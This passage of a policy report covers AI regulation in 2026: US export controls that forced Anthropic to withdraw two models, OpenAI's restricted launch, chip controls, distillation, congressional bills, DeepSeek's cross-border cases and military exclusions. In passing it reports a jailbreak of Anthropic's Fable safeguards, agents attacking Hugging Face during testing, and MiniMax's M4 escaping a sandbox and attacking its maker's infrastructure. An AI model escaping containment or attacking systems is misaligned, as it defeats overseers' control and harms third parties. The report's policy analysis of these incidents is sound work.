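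Reports of a series of small escapes might have warned officials before a large one. The state would also receive many reports of minor incidents, but eighty from a leading developer doesn't seem like too many. LawAI would also have companies report near misses, which would increase the number considerably.

More reports would be of limited use if the state couldn't investigate them. LawAI therefore proposes letting the Office of Emergency Services demand records and testimony, bring in outside experts to help examine the systems involved, and order a developer to investigate specific questions. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years. They would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting by failing to look for them.

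## US export controls and government access before release

None of the three state laws lets an official stop the release of a dangerous model. In June 2026 the federal government used export control law, which Congress wrote for trade in sensitive goods and technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a new model at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, although President Trump had ruled out licences in an executive order that same month.

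### What export controls cover

Export controls limit which goods, software and technology may leave a country and who may receive them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the main American scheme under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that wants to export a controlled item needs a licence, which the bureau can refuse.

"Technology" includes information, such as a design, so an export can happen without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in Ohio shows a controlled design to a colleague who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

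The bureau can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the Commerce Department has used these unpublished letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The government needed no AI statute because Congress had already let officials decide which technologies to control.

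According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before June 2026. The Biden administration had added model weights to the list of controlled items, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025.

### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it.

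Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. It would let a developer ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" got it, and help choose those partners. The public might wait longer, since trusted partners come first, though many summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release. An unsigned draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

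The order covers models based only on their hacking ability, while California's law uses the amount of computation used in training. The order would therefore not cover a model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with biological weapons.

Section 3(c) bars using the framework to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying that doing so "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". A separate article in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required permits without a new law or an existing one to rely on, and the order cited neither. Ten days later, the Commerce Department identified an existing law to rely on.

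### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to Tech Policy Press. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

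Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying with an order about foreigners. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7,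 could find the same ones. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this dispute, but it named the models it tested, while Lutnick's letter gave no technical details. The company also says that government testers examined Fable's safeguards from before and after the dispute and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the earlier version had to be withdrawn worldwide.

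On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

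Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future frontier models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and computing power for official research. Some of this continued work it was already doing with federal agencies, so it is hard to tell how much the ban added. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce".

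### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the order was weak. Rozenshtein considers three things the Commerce Department might have been controlling.

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers.
- **Dangerous answers.** An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool could itself count as controlled technology. This would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.
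- **Any use of the model.** The order covered this, and it is the hardest to defend.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Someone who sends Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights or source code.

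The Commerce Department might reply that a rival could collect enough answers to copy the model. The same article points out that engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules don't treat sharing that version as a deemed export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access from abroad, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover such access.

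The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but its order applied equally to a nurse in Canada. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Despite the legal doubts, Anthropic had complied within hours. Most companies would probably do the same rather than risk penalties while a court decided.

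Suppose the invented Fresno laboratory had received such a letter at the start of the nine months when only its engineers used its large model. Engineers without citizenship or permanent residence would have lost access that day, although the model wasn't on sale anywhere. Their American colleagues could have kept using it without safeguards. Later, the laboratory would have needed a licence to serve its customers in France and Germany. The rules exempt software that is already widely available, so they might not have covered the small model once its weights were public. Export controls can therefore affect frontier development before release, but they restrict access by nationality and don't regulate how a company tests or uses its own model.

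### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI began the release with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

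That wording does not make clear whether officials merely knew who the partners were or had to approve them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) indicates that approval was required. It reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. The company complied but said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

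GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models behind the Hugging Face incident, which had already begun when officials cleared the launch. The officials had been deciding who could buy the model. There is no public sign that they examined how OpenAI was running its tests, and the executive order gave them no power to do so.

### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article by Conner for the left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the government now licenses models in practice. Conner argues that the government set a standard, chose who got early access and decided when the public could have a model, and that these steps together created a licensing regime, though none did alone. He adds that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only because the company had just seen what happened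 to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

The administration can point to the order's disclaimer, and its supporters present the action against Anthropic as a last resort against one uncooperative company. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The last-resort explanation became harder to accept after the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Lee (2026) points out in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that this request showed that the government was not singling Anthropic out.

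"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to these two companies, because Fable could not return and GPT-5.6 could not go on general sale until officials agreed. But two cases don't show that every frontier developer needs permission. The system also lacks much of what normally comes with a licence, such as a published standard, a clear statement of what the company may do, a deadline for the decision, reasons and an appeal. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, but that didn't protect it from the later restrictions.

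The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still withholding the details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Conner lists some of the unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

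The last of these matters to the EU, whose AI Office has the legal power to demand access to a model. An American company could find that its duty to the EU conflicts with its arrangement with the US government, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. They also can't check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company. Conner raises the possibility that an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, though the current secrecy might conceal it.

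There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models to do well on them. Those reasons don't apply to the list of participating companies, the time limits or the process for contesting a decision.

### Chips and training abroad

Holding back an American model does nothing about models trained in other countries. For those, the government relies mainly on export controls on chips.

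Training a frontier model takes so much computation that a developer needs thousands of advanced chips. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 20,000 such chips would need about five months. Because chips are physical objects, sellers can count them and customs officers can stop shipments. A government that controls their sale can therefore slow down a foreign developer over which it has no other authority.

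Chips can still reach buyers who aren't supposed to have them. In early December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he hadn't known about it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A foreign developer may also be able to rent computing power in another country without importing any chips, because the bureau considers cloud computing a service. More efficient training weakens the controls too. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, work that needed 20,000 chips one year would need about 3,300 the next.

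Once a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, controls on the model itself are largely useless. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from a model without having the chips that trained it. The developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It still needs some chips, but far less computation than it took to train the strong model.

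On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competitors.

In November, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, as a standard technique in July talks with the United States. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither view is easy to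 check, because it is hard to tell which of a model's abilities came from another model's answers. If the American official is right, chip controls are weaker than they look, because Chinese companies have been getting part of the benefit of American chips over the internet.

The order against Anthropic would have stopped foreign companies from distilling Fable and Mythos, but only by stopping everyone from using them. A narrower ban on Chinese developers would face the problem Anthropic had in June, because a company that can't verify its users' nationality can't reliably tell who is collecting its models' answers. Developers can look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of accounts asking similar questions, but a careful distiller could spread its requests out.

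### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to give the government a clear legal power to block a dangerous model, but none has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original in July, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explained that this version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revised version drops the override, and Obernolte does not formally sponsor it. It relies on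 independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. Unlike the current practice, the requirement would be authorized by Congress in a statute, which a company could cite when disputing a refusal. Independent organisations would do the testing here too.

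The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public deployment, and it would require models to meet government safety standards. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

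The SAFE AI Act is therefore the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. This requirement might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the bill would make the kind of test that led to it more common, but the evaluators might have noticed the agents' behaviour sooner. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim against OpenAI.

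The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the act's other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

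## Deployment across borders: the case of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. People could use R1 through a free app or website, pay for access through an API, or download its weights and run it themselves. DeepSeek had no office in the European Union. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS, counts 13 jurisdictions that investigated the company after the launch. How much those authorities could achieve depended largely on how people in their country accessed the model.

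### An app, an API and a file

The DeepSeek app gets its answers from a model on DeepSeek's own servers, so the company can change or withdraw the service at any time. If DeepSeek ignores a government, the government can turn to Apple and Google, which distribute the app.

An API also relies on DeepSeek's servers, but the customer is usually a business that builds the model into its own product. If a software company in Lyon sells a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's API, French authorities can order the company to stop selling it, even if DeepSeek never responds to them.

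Downloaded weights run without DeepSeek's servers. The full R1 model has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so it needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who want the full model therefore rent it from a hosting company, which a regulator can usually find. DeepSeek also published smaller versions that run on a laptop, and a regulator has little chance of finding the people who use them.

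| | App or website | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | DeepSeek's servers | DeepSeek's servers | The user's machines or a hosting company's |
| What DeepSeek receives | Questions, files and account details | Customers' requests and payments | Nothing |
| Who can stop it | DeepSeek; app stores can remove the app | DeepSeek or the business customer | Hosts can remove their own copies, but nobody can recall the rest |

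### What Chinese law covers

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and prevent banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include the well-known chatbots, must also carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

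The assessment mostly concerns what the model writes. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and infringement of trade secrets. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label synthetic content with hidden labels in the file's metadata and, in many cases, visible notices. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added the law's first provision on AI. The provision commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it doesn't require developers to run any particular test. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most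 serious network security failures to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million.

The 2023 measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. They therefore don't cover a model in training, a model that only the company's staff use, or a service offered only abroad. Publishing weights isn't in itself a public service either, but anyone who uses those weights to offer a chatbot to the mainland public must comply.

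This exclusion matters for frontier development. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported that its M4 model had escaped a sandbox and attacked the company's infrastructure during testing and training (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). MiniMax strengthened its defences afterwards. The 2023 measures would not have applied to that work because M4 was not yet serving the public, though other Chinese laws on network security could have applied.

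Chinese courts can also hold a provider liable after harm occurs. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion in which the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software. A victim must show both harm and fault on the provider's part. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to users.

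The content rules can affect foreign users indirectly, because a developer may train a model to avoid topics that are sensitive in China and then publish it. Retraining can undo this effect. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a retrained version of R1 that would discuss such topics.

### China's new export rules

Until recently, Chinese AI law contained few rules on publishing weights abroad. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Companies must register before exporting a listed technology. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the registration requirement applies to specified exports while the final list is pending.

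The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", roughly data vital to national security or the economy, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", a broader category. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that the restriction would apply to models of any size. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. It is unclear how the ministries would treat a general model that can both generate malicious code and find flaws.

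According to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, the controls would not cover foreigners' use of apps, websites and APIs, even if the model behind them was on the list. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) contrasts this with transferring the technology or running it on servers overseas, which China wants to supervise more closely. The CCTV-affiliated account also announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could now publish models openly and license them abroad.

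China therefore proposes to control the export of model weights, the route that foreign regulators find hardest to stop. Its officials can act before the weights leave the country, while they have only one company to deal with. But the proposal mainly aims to protect Chinese data, technology and security, so registration doesn't necessarily show that a model is safe.

China has not settled how open its developers should be. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Observers who quoted only the call for open source concluded too quickly that China had chosen openness.

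DeepSeek also faces scrutiny in China. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a Chinese regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic.

### Investigations in Italy, Germany and South Korea

The first foreign cases relied on privacy law, which already applied to DeepSeek's collection of users' data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any company that offers services to people in the Union, wherever the company is based.

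On 30 January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the two companies behind DeepSeek to limit their processing of Italian users' data, with immediate effect. According to the authority's statement, *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante privacy, 2025), the companies had declared that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The authority disagreed. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen reports that the app was already unavailable in Italian app stores, but Italians were still using the website.

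The order concerned DeepSeek's processing of data, which would include data from the website, though CEPS describes it as a ban on the app within 72 hours. It didn't affect the weights, which people in Italy could still download from Hugging Face. Someone who ran R1 on their own computer sent DeepSeek no data to process.

Germany tried to act through the app stores. On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* reports that the commissioner did not impose a fine because she could not have enforced one in China. Instead, on 27 June she notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act.

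Both companies declined to block the app, so it was still available in Germany half a year after the notice. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, gives the next steps as an internal complaint to the two companies and then possibly an out-of-court dispute procedure.

The legal scholar Theodore Christakis thinks the commissioner used the wrong tool. In an article summarized in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, he argues that a notice of this kind doesn't oblige a platform to remove anything and makes private companies judge a complex privacy dispute. He recommends a binding order, which the platform could appeal, under another article of the Digital Services Act. This order would be a last resort against companies that have no European base and won't cooperate.

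Christakis also doubts that DeepSeek broke the rule the commissioner cited. Under European guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from a user has not "transferred" it. But according to the commissioner's report, DeepSeek then passes the data to other companies in China that process it on DeepSeek's behalf. Passing it on could count as a transfer even if collecting it does not.

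South Korea had much more success. New downloads stopped there in mid-February 2025, which a Korean official described as DeepSeek's own decision. The country's privacy commission then found that DeepSeek had sent data abroad without users' consent, including prompts sent to a cloud platform owned by ByteDance. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, DeepSeek told the commission that it had already blocked new transfers of prompts.

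The commission issued its findings as recommendations, which bind a company only if it accepts them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy, let users refuse to have their data sent abroad or used for training, and resumed downloads on 28 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported at the time that the commission had not yet verified that DeepSeek had deleted the data already sent. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

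DeepSeek later cooperated in Italy too. The country's competition authority had complained that the chatbot didn't properly warn Italians that it could invent facts. According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, DeepSeek's commitments included a permanent warning in Italian, an extra warning for medical, legal and financial questions, an Italian translation of its terms, and technical work to reduce the errors. The authority accepted these commitments in December 2025. It closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law (Italian Competition Authority, 2026).

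So regulators can sometimes enforce rules against a company that has no European office. DeepSeek told one Italian authority that it didn't operate in Italy, and before the end of the same year it was negotiating with another. One plausible explanation is that adding a warning banner or translating a policy is easy, whereas complying with Berlin's demand might have meant moving users' data out of China or leaving the German app stores. DeepSeek changed only services it ran itself.

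### How the AI Act applies to a foreign developer

The AI Act covers foreign companies in two main ways. First, it binds any provider that places a model or system on the European market. A free model can count if the company supplies it in the course of business. Under the Act's recitals, a developer can place a model on the market through an API or a direct download, so putting weights on a public site that Europeans use can be enough.

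The other way the Act applies is through the use of a system's output in the Union. Suppose a recruitment firm in Singapore uses a DeepSeek model to rank applicants for a job in Lyon. The Act applies to the firm because people in the Union use the ranking, even though the firm sells no software there. This rule covers AI systems, so a developer of a general-purpose model does not become subject to the Act's model rules merely because some of the model's output ends up in Europe.

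A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing the model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the provider breaks the Act, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. The representative gives officials someone to contact, but the fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models apply to the provider.

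Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a free licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer then doesn't need to have a representative, write technical documentation for the authorities or give information to companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

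None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. Its developer must appoint a representative and meet all the duties, including testing and incident reporting, even if the weights are free.

R1 seems to have fallen below that threshold. It was built on DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common estimate of training compute multiplies these two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, so the exemption probably applied to it. The European Commission could still designate such a model as having systemic risk because of its abilities, and newer models may exceed the threshold.

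The EU may therefore have no grounds to demand a safety test of an open model like R1, even if the developer had an office in Brussels and enforcement were better.

### Can Europe enforce its rules?

CEPS accepts that the AI Act applies to foreign developers on paper but argues that enforcing it depends on Europe having power over the developer, which the Act can't guarantee. An authorised representative can't control copies of a model on other people's computers. Banning an open model would mean enforcing a licence restriction across mirrors and file-sharing networks in many countries.

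Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that foreign companies usually follow EU rules because they want to sell in Europe. A developer that gives its model away loses no revenue if Europeans stop using it, and has no European assets to seize. Such a developer could refuse to pay fines, as the American face-recognition company Clearview AI did when five EU regulators fined it a total of about €100 million under the GDPR.

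This argument is strong for a company that only publishes weights, but most large developers do more. DeepSeek sells API access, and it changed its app to satisfy Korean and Italian authorities. Cerqueira Da Costa also says Alibaba's Qwen models are beyond the EU's reach, but Alibaba owns AliExpress, an online marketplace with many European customers, so the EU has plenty of ways to put pressure on it.

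His compliance figures also need careful reading. He reports that 97 percent of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences but only 12 percent disclose basic training data, and he treats the difference as a failure to meet the legal definition of open source. But the exemption for general-purpose models doesn't require developers to publish training data. A separate duty to summarize that data does apply, though older models have until 2027 to comply.

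If a developer won't cooperate, the EU can act on other companies involved in supplying or using the model:

- **Platforms that host the files.** CEPS recommends giving sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub legal duties, since most downloads pass through them. The Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to accept notices about illegal content. It is untested whether the weights of a model that breaks the AI Act would count, and Apple's and Google's refusals show that a notice may not be enough.
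- **Companies that build products on the model.** A European firm that sells a hiring tool running on R1 is the provider of that tool and must meet the high-risk duties once they start. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a firm that builds the model into a product for that market becomes the provider of the model too.
- **Importers.** Someone in the Union who sells a foreign company's high-risk system under that company's name must check that it has passed its conformity assessment. The Act has no such duty for importing a bare model.

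The second option creates an odd incentive, because European customers take on a developer's duties if it carefully excludes Europe but have fewer duties if it publishes worldwide and ignores the AI Office.

The European Commission is already putting pressure on intermediaries over nudification apps. It has questioned Google, Apple and Meta about how these apps reach people through their platforms, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

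Acting on intermediaries works best against ordinary commercial use. A bank or hospital will normally stop using a model if its regulator tells it to, and removing the files from the best-known sites would make them harder to find. Neither measure would do much about a criminal who already has a copy. This seriously limits the approach against the risk that most worries CEPS, that open models will soon match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. Privacy law has a similar problem with copies. The Berlin commissioner's report notes that removing someone's data from a language model may require retraining the model or deleting it, including every published copy.

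Any effective control on a dangerous open model therefore has to come before its release, when the developer still has the only copy. Some Chinese developers have become more cautious about releases. Ma reports in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and would supply them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. Around the start of December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The companies made these decisions themselves, and Europe had no say in them. MiniMax's arrangement may also deny foreign defenders the capabilities they would need to prepare.

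### International agreements

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty, called the Framework Convention, requires governments to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess risks to them. Governments must also provide for transparency, oversight, accountability and remedies.

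The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each government chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Two governments could therefore treat the same chatbot provider differently and both comply. The convention generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

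The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, but signing doesn't bind a government to carry out the convention. It enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Governments that ratify must report regularly to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose fines. China took no part in the negotiations. Even in a country that has ratified, DeepSeek's duties would come from national law, so regulators there would have the same difficulty enforcing them.

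The G7's Hiroshima framework deals with companies directly, but it is voluntary. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with eleven actions such as testing models, reporting incidents and protecting weights. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has collected companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they follow the code. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not DeepSeek, submitted the first reports. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. They still make companies easier to compare, and a false answer could support a prosecutor in a company's home country who accuses it of misleading the public, an accusation California made against OpenAI.

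The UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Chatham House, a British think tank, doubts that a binding global agreement is possible without a crisis. It argues that the United States has no reason to accept international limits on companies it could regulate itself, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. The objection about weights doesn't apply to DeepSeek's open models, because anyone can already download and test them. Inspectors would still need access to the training process and to models DeepSeek hasn't released.

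## Rules for military AI and the exclusions in civilian law

Armed forces use general AI models, but the civilian laws that bind a model's developer mostly stop applying once the model is in military use. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention and California's SB 53 all exclude military or security activity in some form. Their exclusions differ in scope, so one law can cover a sale that another excludes.

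| Law | Key wording | What it leaves out | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | The system and its military use, whoever runs it | Rules for systems that also have a civilian purpose, and for general-purpose models on the market |
| Framework Convention | "Matters relating to national defence"; activities that protect "national security interests" | Defence entirely; national security if a government so chooses | International law, including human rights law |
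| SB 53 | "Lawful activity of the federal government" | Risks from that activity, when a developer assesses catastrophic risk | The developer's other duties, and risks from other governments' activities |

The AI Act's exclusion depends on how a system is used. It covers private contractors as well as armies, and it covers software that an army bought off the shelf, even if the vendor designed it for hospitals. Under the Act's recitals, if an army lends a military system to a civilian relief effort, the Act applies to the civilian use, and whoever uses the system there must make sure it complies. The exclusion covers national security but not law enforcement, so a face-recognition search for a terrorism suspect could be a high-risk use when the police run it and outside the Act when an intelligence service does.

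The convention does not cover defence. Governments may also choose not to apply it to national security, on the understanding that their security activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

California's carve-out is the narrowest of the three. A developer doesn't have to assess the danger of, for example, a lawful American cyber operation that uses its model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists this exemption among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. The exemption doesn't mention foreign governments, and it doesn't affect every reporting duty. Developers must still report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, whether or not the event meets the definition of catastrophic risk. Read literally, this duty would cover a model that escaped an American unit's control and killed a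 soldier, though federal secrecy rules might stop the developer from learning about or reporting the incident.

### One model, two customers

Suppose the invented Fresno laboratory sells access to its large model to a hospital in Lyon and to the French defence ministry. A software company uses the model to build a tool that ranks the hospital's emergency patients by urgency, while the ministry uses it to build a tool that ranks buildings as possible targets.

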